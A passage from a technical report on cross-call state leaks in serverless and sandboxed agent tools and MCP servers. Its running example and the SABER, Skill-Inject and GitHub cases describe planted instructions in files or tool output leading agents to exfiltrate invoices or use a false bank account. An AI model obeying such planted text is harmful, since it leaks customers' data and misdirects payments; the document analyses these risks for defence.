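This is an integrity leak, and it could lead to a confidentiality leak. The note could contain instructions for Bob's agent to save a copy of his invoices under a particular name. The attacker, as another customer of the service, could then send calls that look for that name until one reached the environment that held the copy. The tool would return the invoices in its ordinary reply, so the attack would work even if the environment had no internet access.

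*SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested how models behave when a dangerous instruction is already in their workspace. The researchers gave 13 models 716 tasks in sandboxed software projects. In one group of tasks, the user's request was harmless, but a project file or a tool's output contained malicious instructions. For example, a harmful command might appear in a Makefile, which lists the commands for building a program. The researchers judged each run by the commands the agent executed and the changes it made, rather than by what it wrote to the user.

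Even the best model committed harmful safety violations in more than 54% of runs, and no model completed more than 31% of the tasks safely. These figures also include tasks without an attacker, in which the model chose a risky command or overlooked a warning, so they do not measure how often models follow a planted note.

Hu and colleagues also ran the same models on Skill-Inject, an existing benchmark with a narrower scope. It hides malicious instructions in skill files, which tell an agent how to do a particular kind of work. The attacks succeeded in 1.2% of cases with Claude Opus 4.6, 20% with GPT-5.4 and 69.7% with DeepSeek-R1. Newer models have since replaced all three.

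Even a low rate could matter in a busy environment. Suppose the environment with the note serves 1,000 more calls from other customers, and half of their agents open the note. Six agents would follow it at a success rate of 1.2%, and 100 would at 20%. The true number could be lower, because agents normally get instructions from skill files, not stray notes. SABER started every task in a fresh workspace, so it did not test whether a file could pass from one user's call to another's.

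### When the note reaches only Alice

The same note could also mislead Alice. If she later asks her agent to prepare a payment to the supplier, it may open `README.txt` in its own folder and use the false account number. This is a leak between two steps of one task, not between tenants. A separate environment for each customer would protect Bob from the note but not Alice. A separate environment for each session would not protect her either, because both steps belong to the same session.

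Alice also wants most of this state to last. The payment step may need the price sheets that the first step exported, so a rule that deleted them along with the note would break her task. Her developers instead have to limit what an agent can do after it reads an untrusted file, for example by requiring her approval for any new bank account.

Saving the text to disk makes it harder to recognise as untrusted. While the text was in the workbook, the model had evidence that it came from a supplier. `README.txt` doesn't show where the text came from, and if Alice returns to the same files next week in a new conversation, the model has no record of how it got there.

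Permissions can also linger between steps. Rashidi describes PORTICO, a system that gives an agent permission for one part of a task and withdraws it when that part ends. If Alice had allowed her agent to use the payment system for a single transfer, the agent could not use that permission to follow instructions in a note it read afterwards.

### Why agents cannot always start clean

Some platforms discard changes to files when execution ends. IT Brief New Zealand reports that Google's Cloud Run sandboxes do this, although developers can export files and import them into a later run. Discarding changes suits a single calculation better than a long task.

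*TideSand* (Li, Li et al., 2026) reports that agent sandboxes keep files, processes and memory between calls, and may stay allocated for an entire task, even while the agent waits for the model. A coding agent might install libraries in its first call, change the code in the next ten and then run the tests. Google advertises that its agent development kit lets an agent load up to 100 MB of data once and analyse it several times.

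Losing that state can cause enough trouble that developers work to prevent it. In a forum thread about OpenAI's containers, *What is the best practice for keeping containers alive?*, a contributor suggests having a cheap model run a trivial script every ten minutes or so.

A clean start can also confuse the agent. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that after a system restores an earlier environment, the history of tool calls may describe effects that no longer exist. Suppose Alice's agent has a record of saving `cleaned.csv`, but its next call runs in an environment without her file. The script may fail, which lets the model detect the problem. But if Bob's agent has left a `cleaned.csv` there, the script succeeds, and the record gives the model a reason to trust the wrong file.

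Restoring a sandbox to an earlier state is harder when the agent has also changed systems outside it. Guo and colleagues describe an agent that corrects records in a remote database and writes a local report of the changes. Restoring only the local files removes the report but leaves the database changes in place. Their system, Planarian, saves local files and running processes together with instructions for undoing supported changes to remote services. After a restore, it provides a description of the restored state for the agent harness, the program that runs the model and its tools, to add to the model's context. In tests on system and database administration, Planarian increased task time by 1% to 3%.

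Restoring an environment can remove a malicious file only if the saved copy is older than the file. If Planarian had saved Alice's environment after her agent exported the workbook, restoring it would bring the note back.

Long-lived sandboxes are also expensive. Li and colleagues ran three OpenAI models on a set of command-line tasks and found that processors and memory for the sandboxes made up 16% to 74% of the total cost. Their system, TideSand, moves the memory of waiting sandboxes to disk so that one machine can serve more of them. This raised throughput by a factor of 3.8 to 10 compared with reserving resources for each sandbox. TideSand still gives each agent its own sandbox. Sharing the sandboxes themselves to save money would bring back the problem of Alice's note.

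### AgentX and the missing file

In *AgentX*, Tokal, Jha and colleagues (2025) tried to keep state across calls on Lambda. They turned each MCP server into a separate Lambda function, and one of these servers ran Python scripts that the model wrote. Their agents used the servers to search the web, plot share prices and summarise research papers.

The agents sometimes needed files from earlier calls, so the researchers added sessions:

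1. At the start of a task, the application sends each server a request to initialise a session.
2. The server creates a unique session identifier, returns it and stores it in DynamoDB, an AWS database that every environment can reach.
3. The agents attach the identifier to their later calls, which lets the server keep track of the session's files in `/tmp`.
4. At the end of the task, the application sends a DELETE request, and the server removes the session from the database.

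The identifier shows which task a call belongs to, but Lambda does not use it to choose an environment. Suppose Alice's first call saves `prices.csv` in one environment and her second call, which should plot the prices, runs in another. The second environment can find her session in the database, but the file is still on the first one's disk. If the function has ten environments and calls go to them at random, the plot fails nine times out of ten. A task that had to read the file in three later calls would succeed, on average, once in a thousand attempts.

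A developer could easily miss this in testing, because one agent that makes one call at a time will usually get the same warm environment each time, and its files will appear to persist. The failures start when many customers use the tool at once, or when Alice waits so long before her next question that Lambda ends the idle environment.

The DELETE request removes a session from the database but leaves its files in `/tmp`. Bob's agent can therefore find Alice's file after her session has ended, even though Alice may be unable to find it during her own task.

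Tokal and colleagues avoided local files where they could. Because Lambda has no persistent local storage, they replaced the usual MCP file server in their Lambda tests with one that reads and writes documents in S3, AWS's storage service. They added a sentence to each user's request telling the agent to use a particular S3 folder, and changed the document-search tool to accept an S3 address instead of a local path.

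Any environment can open a file in S3, so Alice's second call would find her prices wherever it ran. One folder was enough for an experiment, but in a service with many tenants, a single shared folder would make the attacker's note available in every environment, as a shared volume would. Each tenant would need a separate folder and credentials that open only that folder.

The sentence in the prompt does not enforce anything either. A script can still write to `/tmp` if the model fails to follow the instruction or an attacker's text overrides it. S3 stores only what the agent saves there, so Python variables and running programs would still be lost when a call moved to another environment.

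### How hosted code tools keep and expire containers

Developers can avoid much of this work by letting an AI company run the code. As of December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer tools that keep a container or sandbox between calls, but their rules differ.

Anthropic's *Code execution tool* starts a new container for each request unless the developer passes back the identifier of an earlier one. All commands the model runs within one request share the container. Anthropic saves the container's state after about five idle minutes, and a later request with the identifier can restore it for up to 30 days after the container was created. Files survive, and Python variables can too if the developer uses a recent version of the tool and lets the model's code call other tools.

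Anthropic's replies also include an expiry time for the container, but it is earlier than the final limit and moves forward as the container is used. A developer who mistook it for that limit would think Alice's data was gone when a request could still restore it.

OpenAI's *Code Interpreter* describes two modes. In explicit mode, the developer creates a container and supplies its identifier. In automatic mode, OpenAI looks for an earlier code call in the model's context and reuses that call's container if it is still active. Otherwise, it creates a new one. A container expires after 20 minutes without use, and OpenAI then permanently discards its data. Listing or changing the container's files restarts the 20 minutes.

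Google Cloud's *Code Execution* describes sandboxes for untrusted code that can keep their state for up to 14 days, and developers can change this period. Google Cloud's *Managed Agents API on Agent Platform sandbox environment* gives a seven-day limit that restarts with every interaction.

| Service | When calls share state | How long the state can last |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The request includes an earlier container's identifier | 30 days after creation |
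| OpenAI | The context includes a call that used an active container, or the developer supplies an identifier | 20 minutes without use |
| Google Cloud, Code Execution | The calls go to the same sandbox | Up to 14 days, adjustable |
| Google Cloud, Managed Agents | The interactions use the same environment identifier | 7 days after the last interaction |

These tools make reuse a deliberate choice. On an ordinary Lambda function, Bob reaches Alice's environment because it happens to be free. With a hosted tool, he reaches it only if the application sends the wrong identifier or the wrong conversation. That can still happen, and a warm Lambda function is one way to cause it:

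```python
container_id = None       # survives between calls

def handler(event, context):
    global container_id
    reply = ask_model(event["question"], container=container_id)
    container_id = reply.container.id
    return reply.text
```

The developer kept the container's identifier in a global variable so that the function could use the files from Alice's first question when answering her second. But if Bob's call comes next in the same environment, the function sends his question to Alice's container, and his agent can open her payroll even if that container is perfectly isolated from every other one.

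Anthropic limits each container to one workspace, which a developer's organisation uses to group its API use. If that organisation serves all its customers from one workspace, this limit does not separate Alice from Bob. The application has to store each container's identifier with its owner and session, and check both against the verified user before every request.

Google's Managed Agents also let developers share an environment deliberately, by giving several agents the same environment identifier. If a developer has enabled network access, agents can install software packages there, and the packages remain for later interactions. A malicious package could therefore affect every agent that shares the environment. The seven-day limit would never remove the package from an environment that somebody uses every day.

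Network restrictions help prevent data theft. Anthropic's containers and Google's Code Execution sandboxes have no internet access, and Managed Agents have none unless the developer allows it. But these restrictions do not stop a planted note from reaching the model, because the tool itself returns the text.

Some applications give a model a hosted container and a second place to run code, such as the user's own computer. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes uses the wrong one or behaves as if the two shared files and variables. It advises developers to explain the difference in the model's instructions and to pass results between the two explicitly. The same confusion can leave data behind during clean-up, because deleting Alice's payroll in one place does not delete a copy in the other.

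### The search for a real case

Shen and colleagues include this kind of fault in their list of 38 threats to systems that use MCP. Their category MCP-06, on failures to isolate tenants, covers server processes that handle several tenants' requests without resetting state between them. In one scenario, data from customer A's conversation remains in memory while the server handles customer B's request. Two other categories cover malicious instructions in the files and data that an agent reads. The attack on Bob combines both kinds of threat.

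The list does not show how often these threats occur. The researchers meant to include only threats that someone had carried out, in a laboratory or in real use. However, their main sources for MCP-06 are an earlier threat classification and an industry risk list, and the three attack scenarios for MCP-06 are hypothetical.

The two real incidents they describe in detail took other routes. In early 2025, attackers put malicious files in public GitHub repositories. When a developer's assistant read one of these files through an MCP tool, hidden text in the file led the assistant to send out data from private repositories. In the other incident, a flaw in mcp-remote, a program that connects clients to remote servers, let a malicious server run commands on the client's computer.

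Rashidi reviewed 39 papers on the safety of running agents' actions and used a US government database to confirm four security flaws. One let code escape from a container to its host, and another allowed command injection in GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio. The other two affected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and let a malicious project run code or steal data before the user agreed to trust the project. At Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, a hacking contest, participants demonstrated vulnerabilities in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor, another programming tool.

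Shen and colleagues and Rashidi describe no incident in which a file from one customer's call misled another customer's agent in a reused environment. The separate flaw in MCP's software kits affects calls that share a process at the same time. The complete attack on Bob remains theoretical, but there is some evidence for each part: files do survive on Lambda, an agent obeyed a malicious file in the GitHub case, and data reached the wrong user in the ChatGPT leak of 2023.

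It would also be hard to notice. Bob's logs would show his agent reading a text file in its own working folder, and Lambda would probably have ended the environment before anyone investigated the payment. Researchers may not be looking for such cases either, since none of the 17 categories Rashidi sorted the papers into is devoted to leaks between successive calls.

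## Calls that share a process at the same time (late 2025–2026)

The planted note could reach Bob's agent because his call came after Alice's in the same environment. Some platforms let both calls run there at the same time, so data can pass between them before either finishes. Cleaning up between calls doesn't prevent this, because a busy environment may never be idle. Groundhog's reset also assumes each container handles one call at a time.

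A function can be safe under ordinary reuse and still fail when calls overlap. This version of the file-analysis tool is in JavaScript:

```javascript
let fileId = null;                 // shared by every call in this thread

export const handler = async (event) => {
  fileId = event.fileId;
  await checkAccess(event.user, fileId);
  return await total(fileId);
};
```

On an ordinary Lambda function this code works, since each call sets `fileId` before using it and no other call can change it in the meantime. The word `await` marks a point where a call pauses for a slower operation. If the platform allows overlapping calls, the same thread can work on another one during the pause:

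1. Alice's call sets `fileId` to her payroll and pauses while a database checks that she may open it.
2. Bob's call sets `fileId` to his invoices and pauses for its own check.
3. Alice's check succeeds. Her call resumes, reads `fileId` and totals Bob's invoices.

Alice receives Bob's total even though both access checks were correct. Creating the variable inside the handler prevents this by giving each call its own.

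### How many calls an environment accepts

Google's Cloud Run lets developers choose how many requests an instance may handle at once. According to Google Cloud's *Maximum concurrent requests for services*, the default limit is 80 for services deployed from the web console, and 80 per virtual processor for new services deployed with the command-line tool or Terraform, a program for managing cloud resources. Developers can raise the limit to 1,000. Cloud Run may send an instance fewer requests than the limit if the instance's processors are busy.

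Google Cloud states that Cloud Run does not isolate concurrent requests in the same instance from each other. It recommends a limit of one request at a time per instance for code that relies on global state that two requests cannot share. With that setting, the JavaScript function would be safe again, but Bob's call could still find files left by one of Alice's earlier calls.

A limit of 1 also costs more. Google Cloud gives the example of 400 clients that each make three requests per second, or 1,200 per second in total. If each request took a tenth of a second, about 120 would run at once. They would need 120 instances with a limit of 1, but only two with a limit of 80.

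AWS long avoided the problem by giving each Lambda environment one call at a time. At its re:Invent conference in late 2025, AWS introduced an alternative, Lambda Managed Instances, which runs functions on virtual machines in the customer's own account. There, one environment can handle many calls at once, which saves money when calls spend most of their time waiting for a database or another service, as calls to many agent tools do.

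AWS's *Understanding the Lambda Managed Instances execution environment* describes other changes that affect leftover state. Lambda no longer freezes an environment between calls, so a background program that Alice's call started can keep running without waiting for another call. If one of the processes that handle calls crashes, the environment keeps running with the others, whereas ordinary Lambda would restart the runtime and clear its global variables.

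Lambda also handles timeouts differently, reporting an error to the caller without stopping the code. An agent that sees the error may retry, so two copies of the same job can run at once. If the job is a payment, the supplier may be paid twice. A malicious script could also keep running after its call times out and read files that later calls save. Unlike Avrahami's code, it would not have to take over the runtime first.

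Developers can lower the limit on Managed Instances too, but AWS's *Best practices for Lambda Managed Instances* warns that environments with very low limits may reject calls and have trouble scaling. An ordinary Lambda function is simpler for a tool that must handle one call at a time.

### What overlapping calls share in each language

On Managed Instances, the risk depends on the programming language. AWS sets a default limit for each language, and its *Rust support for Lambda Managed Instances* gives the limit for Rust.

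| Language | Default limit per virtual processor | What overlapping calls share in memory |
|---|---|---|
| Node.js | 64 | Global variables, if the calls are in the same worker thread |
| Java | 32 | The handler object and static fields |
| .NET | 32 | State that the developer must make safe to share |
| Python | 16 | Nothing directly, since each call has its own process |
| Rust | 8 | The handler object |

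An environment with four virtual processors could therefore run up to 256 Node.js calls at once. AWS's *Node.js runtime for Lambda Managed Instances* warns against storing the current user in a global variable, the same mistake as in the JavaScript function.

According to AWS's *Java runtime for Lambda Managed Instances*, Lambda loads a Java handler object once and lets many threads use it. AWS tells developers to make shared data thread-safe, meaning that several threads can use it without corrupting it. In one example, AWS replaces an ordinary list and cache with thread-safe versions.

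Thread safety does not keep users' data separate, however. If the `rows` list from the earlier example were a thread-safe static list in Java, simultaneous calls would not corrupt it, but it would still hold both Alice's payroll and Bob's invoices. AWS's corrected example stores every call's input in the cache under the same fixed key. The example leaks nothing because it never reads that entry back, but a developer who added code to read it could get another user's input.

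AWS's *Python runtime for Lambda Managed Instances* explains that concurrent Python calls run in separate processes, each with its own memory, so they don't share global variables. Each process still handles one call after another. An environment with 16 processes would have 16 separate `rows` lists, and any of them could hold Alice's salaries when Bob's call arrives.

The processes also share one `/tmp` directory. The first version of the file-analysis tool saves every spreadsheet as `/tmp/input.csv`, which causes a leak on ordinary Lambda only if a download fails. On Managed Instances, Bob's download can replace Alice's file after her download succeeds but before her analysis begins, so she receives the total of his invoices.

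If other calls overwrite the file at random moments, on average *r* times per second, and Alice's file has to stay in place for *w* seconds, the chance of a mix-up is

1 − e^(−*rw*).

With a gap of 50 milliseconds, the chance is about 5% at one other call per second and 39% at ten. A developer who tests the tool with one call at a time would never see the fault.

AWS suggests either locking shared files or giving each request its own file names. Locking makes Bob's call wait until Alice's has finished, which loses some of the benefit of running the calls at the same time. Unique names avoid the collision but do not hide the files, so if the tool runs scripts written by a model, Bob's script can list the directory while Alice's payroll is in it.

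A function that empties `/tmp` at the end of every call works well on ordinary Lambda, but on Managed Instances it could delete the spreadsheet that Bob's call is about to read. Each call has to track its own files and delete only those.

Python's separate processes may not stop requests to an ordinary web application from sharing state. AWS's *Lambda Managed Instances* describes an adapter that lets existing web servers run on Lambda, including those written with Express (Node.js) and FastAPI (Python). The adapter forwards several requests to the application at once, and they share its global variables and in-memory caches. AWS expects most such applications to work without modification because web frameworks can already handle concurrent requests, but a developer's own code may rely on Lambda sending one request at a time.

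### Two clients with the same request number

Many MCP servers are web applications of this kind. In February 2026, GitHub's security advisory *GHSA-345P-7CG4-V4C7* (2026) disclosed that MCP's TypeScript software development kit could send one client's responses to another. The advisory traces the flaw, CVE-2026-25536, to two separate faults in how servers reuse objects.

A server built with the kit has two main parts. The server object holds the tools, and the transport object receives requests over the web and returns the answers. A developer might set them up like this:

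```typescript
const server = buildServer();              // registers the tools
const transport = new StreamableHTTPServerTransport(
  { sessionIdGenerator: undefined });      // stateless mode
await server.connect(transport);           // runs once, at start-up

app.post("/mcp", (req, res) => transport.handleRequest(req, res));
```

The transport keeps a table that links each request's number to the connection waiting for the answer. Clients built with the kit count their requests from 0, so two of them can easily use the same number:

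1. Alice's client sends request 1, asking for her payroll total. The transport links number 1 to Alice's connection.
2. Bob's client sends its own request 1 while Alice's is still running. The transport overwrites the entry, which now links number 1 to Bob's connection.
3. The tool finishes Alice's total. The transport looks up number 1 and sends the answer to Bob.
4. Bob's client is waiting for an answer to request 1, so it accepts the payroll total as its own.

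This leak can happen without an attacker and can affect every type of request. According to GitHub's *CVE-2026-25536*, it happens even when the server has correctly authorised each request, because the mix-up comes after the authorisation check.

The clients did nothing wrong either. Alexander (2026), in *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles*, explains that the number lets the sender match an answer to its own request. It was never meant to distinguish senders. The transport's table therefore had the same weakness as a result cache whose key leaves out the caller.

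Three conditions have to hold: the server reuses one transport for several clients, their requests overlap in time, and the overlapping requests have the same number. An ordinary Lambda function normally doesn't meet the second. The same server on Cloud Run with default settings could meet all three.

GitHub says matching request numbers are "virtually guaranteed" because every client counts from 0, but matches are more likely for some clients than for others. Two programs that have been open all day may have reached 7 and 212, so their next requests would not collide. But Alexander reports that ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call, and that Claude.ai did the same until recently. If such a client also restarts its count each time, its tool calls will nearly always have the same low number.

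### One server object with several transports

The other fault occurs when a developer avoids the shared table by creating a new transport for each client but still connects them all to one server object. The server object stores only one transport, so when Bob's client connects, his transport replaces Alice's.

Any message the server sends while Alice's tool is still running may then go to Bob. It could be a progress report, a question such as whether to delete three files, or a request for the client's model to write text, with a prompt that might include part of her payroll. A message sent during a call leaks silently only if Bob's connection has a request with the same number in progress. Otherwise the transport raises an error. General announcements that do not belong to any request always go to the client that connected last.

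GitHub's advisory is inconsistent about where final answers go. Its overview says they reach the right client, but a more detailed passage says this depends on timing. If Alice's request arrives before Bob's transport replaces hers, the answer goes to her. If it arrives on her old transport afterwards, the answer goes to Bob's transport and her client eventually times out.

The advisory also describes a stateless server with a new transport for each request as safe if its tools only return results. That seems too optimistic given the advisory's own detailed explanation, because Bob's transport could replace Alice's after hers connects but before her request reaches the server object. Creating a new server object and a new transport for each request avoids this risk.

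| How the server uses the objects | Can answers mix in a shared transport? | Can messages mix in a shared server object? |
|---|---|---|
| One transport and one server object for everybody | Yes | Yes |
| A new transport per request, one server object | No | Yes |
| A new transport per session, one server object | No | Yes |
| New objects for each request or session | No | No |

### Why stateless servers were the most exposed

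The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the MCP project, notes that MCP sessions were optional before July 2026. A server that used them had to find the right transport whenever a client sent back its session identifier, so developers created a transport for each session, usually with its own server object.

Stateless mode has no identifier to remind the developer to create a second transport. GitHub describes using one server and one transport for all requests as the "natural but incorrect pattern". This pattern resembles AWS's advice to create reusable objects outside the handler, which is sound for a list of tools but not for an object that tracks which caller is waiting for a response.

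Alexander notes that the official software kits implement stateless mode just by not generating a session identifier. The transport still had its table of unfinished requests, but a developer could reasonably take "stateless" to mean that the objects were safe to share.

### From silent leak to error message

The faults affect versions 1.10.0 to 1.25.3 of the TypeScript kit. Sharing is still unsafe in version 1.26.0, but a server object now raises an error if the developer connects it to a second transport while the first is still attached, and a stateless transport raises one if it receives a second request. The new version also cancels unfinished work when a connection closes, so that late messages do not reach the next client.

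After the upgrade, a server with the faulty set-up will therefore answer one request and fail on the next. An outage is easier to notice than a leak, and the error message includes an instruction to create separate objects. In the example above, this means moving everything before `app.post` into the function that handles each request. Developers who can't upgrade can make the same change with the old version.

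The fix took time to reach other packages. GitLab's *GHSA-w2fm-25vw-vh7f* (2026) covers mcp-handler, the hosting company Vercel's package for building MCP servers. Versions before 1.1.0 still let an application supply a vulnerable version of the TypeScript kit. The advisory appeared on 1 April, eight weeks after the one for the kit. It warns that concurrent requests could share authentication details as well as tool results, but does not explain how. If a tool used those details to decide whose files to open, Bob's call could fetch Alice's data even if the answer went to the right connection.

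None of these advisories reports that the flaw exposed a real user's data. Such a leak would be hard to find afterwards, because the server's record of Alice's request would show a permitted user receiving a correct answer.

### Sessions that did not check their owner

In July 2026, OSV's *CVE-2026-52869* (2026) disclosed a different problem in MCP's Python kit, which affected servers with sessions and did not depend on two calls overlapping. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3482* (2026) explains that the kit kept each client's session in the server's memory and looked it up by its identifier alone.

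Suppose Alice's session identifier ends up in a log that Bob can read. Bob signs in as himself and sends a request with her identifier. The server confirms that Bob's access token is valid and that the session exists, but does not check whether the session belongs to Bob, so his request runs in Alice's session.

With Streamable HTTP, the current transport, the server's response goes to Bob, so he can read data as well as change it. With the older SSE transport, the response goes to Alice's connection, so Bob can still make the server act in her session but does not see the response.

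The session identifiers are random, so Bob would have to obtain one from a log or by watching network traffic. That makes the Python flaw harder to exploit than the one in the TypeScript kit, which can leak data by accident. Both flaws still have a severity score of 7.1 out of 10. The Python flaw did not affect stateless servers, because they kept no sessions for Bob to enter.

Every version of the Python kit before 1.27.2 has the flaw in its SSE transport, and those from 1.8.0 onward also have it in Streamable HTTP. Version 1.27.2 records who created each session. If anyone else presents the session's identifier, the server replies "not found", just as it does for a session that doesn't exist, so the intruder doesn't learn that the identifier is genuine.

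This fix leaves a gap for hosted assistants. The kit identifies a session's owner by the application that connected and, if the access token supplies it, by the individual user. If Alice and Bob use the same assistant, the application is the same for both, so without a user identifier Bob could still enter Alice's session after the upgrade. OSV therefore advises developers to make sure the kit receives the user's identifier from the token. Developers who wrote their own authentication also have to add the check themselves.

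### The Asana leak of 2025

An MCP server run by Asana, which makes project-management software, exposed data between real customers. Asana launched the server on 1 May 2025 and took it offline on 4 June after discovering a bug. According to the security company UpGuard (2025), users may have been able to see projects, tasks and other information from other organisations. TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* reports that the bug affected about 1,000 customers. UpGuard found no indication that attackers had used the bug or that anyone had viewed another customer's data.

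The public evidence doesn't support a link between this incident and the flaws in the software kits. Lyons (2025) noted in The Register that Asana gave no details of the coding error. Asana said only that the bug was in its own code. That does not rule out the fault in the TypeScript kit, since a developer could also have avoided that fault by changing the server's own code.

Adversa AI, another security company, attributes the leak to cached answers that the server returned without rechecking the tenant. If so, the cause was closer to a shared result cache than to two clients with the same request number. But Asana has not publicly confirmed this explanation, and Adversa AI does not show how it reached its conclusion.

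### How MCP treats sessions now

The current version of MCP, from July 2026, has no sessions, so a server that supports only this version has no session identifier for Bob to steal. For state that must last between calls, Model Context Protocol (2026) recommends handles, such as the basket number in the earlier shopping example.

Handles can also leak, and more easily than session identifiers, because they appear in chat logs and in instructions to other agents. A server can make a leaked handle useless to others by checking the caller's identity on every call, but a server without user accounts cannot do this. Alexander recommends that such servers generate handles with at least 128 bits of randomness and let them expire.

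The new version also removes the separate requests in which a server could send a question to the wrong client. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) gives each client request its own response stream and doesn't allow the server to send requests to the client. If a tool needs to ask Alice whether to delete three files, it ends her call with a result that contains the question, and her client repeats the call with the answer attached.

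The repeated call may reach a different environment, so the server sends the client any details it will need, and the client returns them with that call. In Model Context Protocol's example, these details are a step number and a list of three file names, encoded but not encrypted. A client could alter the list before returning it. A careful server would check that the details are unchanged and belong to the caller before it deletes anything.

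Under the new rules, a client must not reuse a request number while its own earlier request with that number is unanswered, but Alice's and Bob's clients can still both send request 1. A server that stored their connections under the number alone would mix them up as before, so preventing this depends entirely on how the server is built.

Few servers should have trouble giving up sessions. Alexander cites a survey in which a language model classified the code of 1,000 randomly chosen open-source MCP servers. The survey found that 90% did not use the session identifier in their own code, and 2.5% used it to store application data. Servers that depend on sessions can stay on an older version of the protocol until their developers replace the sessions, and software development kits that support several versions keep the session code for the older ones. A Python server that still accepts sessions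 therefore needs the July fix even if it also supports the new protocol.

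## Cloud platforms isolate by tenant, session or run (November 2025–July 2026)

Lambda ignores the caller's identity when it chooses an environment for an ordinary function, so a server can verify Bob's identity and still run his call among Alice's files. The AgentX researchers had the opposite problem, where Alice's second call could not find the files from her first. Between November 2025 and July 2026, AWS and Google released products that let an application decide which calls may share an environment. Lambda's tenant isolation mode separates tenants, Lambda MicroVMs usually separate sessions, and Google's Cloud Run sandboxes can separate every run of a program.

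### Lambda's tenant isolation mode

AWS (2025) announced tenant isolation mode on 19 November. Until then, a company that wanted this separation had to create a function for each tenant and route the requests itself. According to AWS's *Tenant isolation*, Lambda now does the routing:

1. The application calls the function with a tenant identifier, such as the number of Alice's company. A call without one fails.
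2. Lambda looks for a free environment that belongs to this identifier.
3. If there is none, Lambda creates one and assigns it to the identifier.
4. After the call, the environment stays available, but only to later calls with the same identifier.

Bob's call has a different identifier, so it cannot reach the environment that holds Alice's spreadsheet. This stops the `rows` list and the fixed file name from leaking data between tenants, even if the developer never finds either bug. It also limits Avrahami's attack, because an intruder who takes over the runtime sees only later events from the tenant whose call let them in.

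The mode does not clean an environment between calls from the same tenant. An attacker's `README.txt` left behind after Alice's first call may still be there during her next one. If the tenant identifier covers her whole company, a colleague may also find the payroll there, even without permission to see it.

Developers can choose a smaller unit, such as a user or session, because Lambda only compares the identifiers and doesn't check what they stand for. If every call had a new random identifier, no environment would receive a second call, which would give sequential request isolation. But every call would also be a cold start, and AWS charges for each new environment in this mode.

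Like the key of a result cache, the identifier should come from the verified access token, not from arguments the model fills in.

### One execution role for every tenant

All tenants' calls run with the permissions of the function's single execution role. Suppose the company turns on tenant isolation for `run_script`, and the role can read every customer's uploads. A malicious script in Alice's environment can take the role's credentials from the environment variables and use them to download Bob's invoices from storage, even though the two customers never share an environment.

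The company's own code could obtain narrower credentials for each tenant and give the script only those. But the script still runs in the same environment as the handler, and at Zapier, researchers recovered a function's credentials from memory after the software had deleted them from the variables. For untrusted code, it is safer to give the role itself very few permissions, as at Langfuse.

Tenant isolation also has limits. A developer can turn it on only when creating a function, so an existing tool has to move to a new function. The mode does not work with SnapStart or with Lambda Managed Instances, where calls can overlap. It also does not work with provisioned concurrency, which keeps environments ready in advance. In the second quarter of 2026, AWS extended the mode to calls from its message queues and event streams, according to AWS's *Serverless ICYMI Q2 2026* (2026).

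### The environment limit with 10,000 users

Lambda allows a function 2,500 tenant-isolated environments for every 1,000 concurrent executions that the developer has configured. Idle environments count towards the limit.

Suppose that the file-analysis tool has 10,000 users, each with their own identifier, and a setting of 1,000 concurrent executions. At most 2,500 users, a quarter of the total, can have an environment at any moment, and fewer if some of them make several calls at once. To give every user an environment at the same time, the function would need

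10,000 / 2,500 × 1,000 = 4,000 concurrent executions.

Most users are not active at the same time, so the real need depends on how often they call and how long Lambda keeps idle environments. The 2025 measurements on ordinary functions found five to six minutes. If tenant-isolated environments last six minutes, calls take a negligible time, and each user calls at random moments, on average every *m* minutes, the expected number of users with a live environment is

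10,000 × (1 − e^(−6/*m*)).

This is about 950 users at one call per hour and about 4,500, well over the limit, at one call every ten minutes. The function reaches 2,500 when users call about every 21 minutes.

At that rate, the tool receives eight calls per second. If each takes two seconds, about 16 run at once, less than 2% of the 1,000 that the developer configured. A developer who watches only the number of running calls would not notice the function approaching the limit. AWS's guide to the mode gives the limit but doesn't describe what happens when a function reaches it. Lambda might remove idle environments early or reject calls, and the difference would matter a great deal to Bob.

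Infrequent use also raises the price, because AWS charges for each new tenant-isolated environment. The rate in Northern Virginia is $0.000167 per gigabyte of memory. In AWS's pricing example, 1,000 tenants make ten million two-second calls a month with a cold-start rate of 2%, and isolation accounts for $33 of the $369 total.

For the 10,000 users who call once an hour, about 90% of calls would be cold starts under the same assumptions about idle environments. With 1 GB of memory and 7.2 million two-second calls a month, the company would pay about $240 for computing and $1,090 for isolation. Agents tend to make calls in bursts, which would lower the isolation cost because only the first call in each burst would need a new environment.

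### Lambda MicroVMs

With tenant isolation, a Lambda function keeps its ordinary life cycle, so Alice's files may disappear between two steps of her task. In June 2026, AWS released Lambda MicroVMs, a separate product for work that needs its files to last. They use the same Firecracker software as Lambda functions, but the application decides when each MicroVM starts and ends.

AWS's *Run isolated sandboxes with full lifecycle control* and AWS's developer guide describe the process:

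1. The developer uploads the application's code and a Dockerfile, which lists the commands for setting up its environment.
2. Lambda runs those commands, starts the application and saves a snapshot of its memory and disk. AWS calls this a MicroVM image.
3. When Alice begins a session, the company's software asks Lambda for a new MicroVM. It starts from the snapshot, with the application already running, and has its own web address.
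4. The software sends Alice's tool calls to that address with a short-lived access token. Her files, variables and running programs remain between calls.
5. If no request arrives for a set time, Lambda can suspend the MicroVM. It saves the memory and disk, and stops charging for computing. The next request can resume the MicroVM automatically.
6. When the session ends, the software terminates the MicroVM.

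In AWS's example, a MicroVM suspends after 15 idle minutes. AWS warns that programs that create unique values or open network connections before the snapshot may need extra code, because all MicroVMs from one image start as copies of that snapshot.

A MicroVM can last at most eight hours, including suspended time, according to the AWS FAQ. The launch post calls this limit "total runtime", which a developer could take to exclude suspended time. If Alice's session starts at 9 a.m., its MicroVM cannot last beyond 5 p.m., even if she uses it for only ten minutes. Work she needs the next day has to be stored outside the MicroVM.

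AWS (2026) recommends a separate MicroVM for each user or job, but the product does not enforce this. Yan Cui, a consultant on serverless software, points out that the application must track which MicroVM belongs to which tenant and decide when to clean up. If the application mixes them up, Bob's call can go to Alice's MicroVM, just as his question could go to her hosted code container.

MicroVMs have an advantage over tenant isolation mode in controlling permissions. The launch command in AWS's example specifies an execution role for the new MicroVM, so a developer could give Alice's MicroVM a role that can access only her company's files. A script that stole that role's credentials could not use them to read Bob's invoices.

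### A resumed session brings back its intruder

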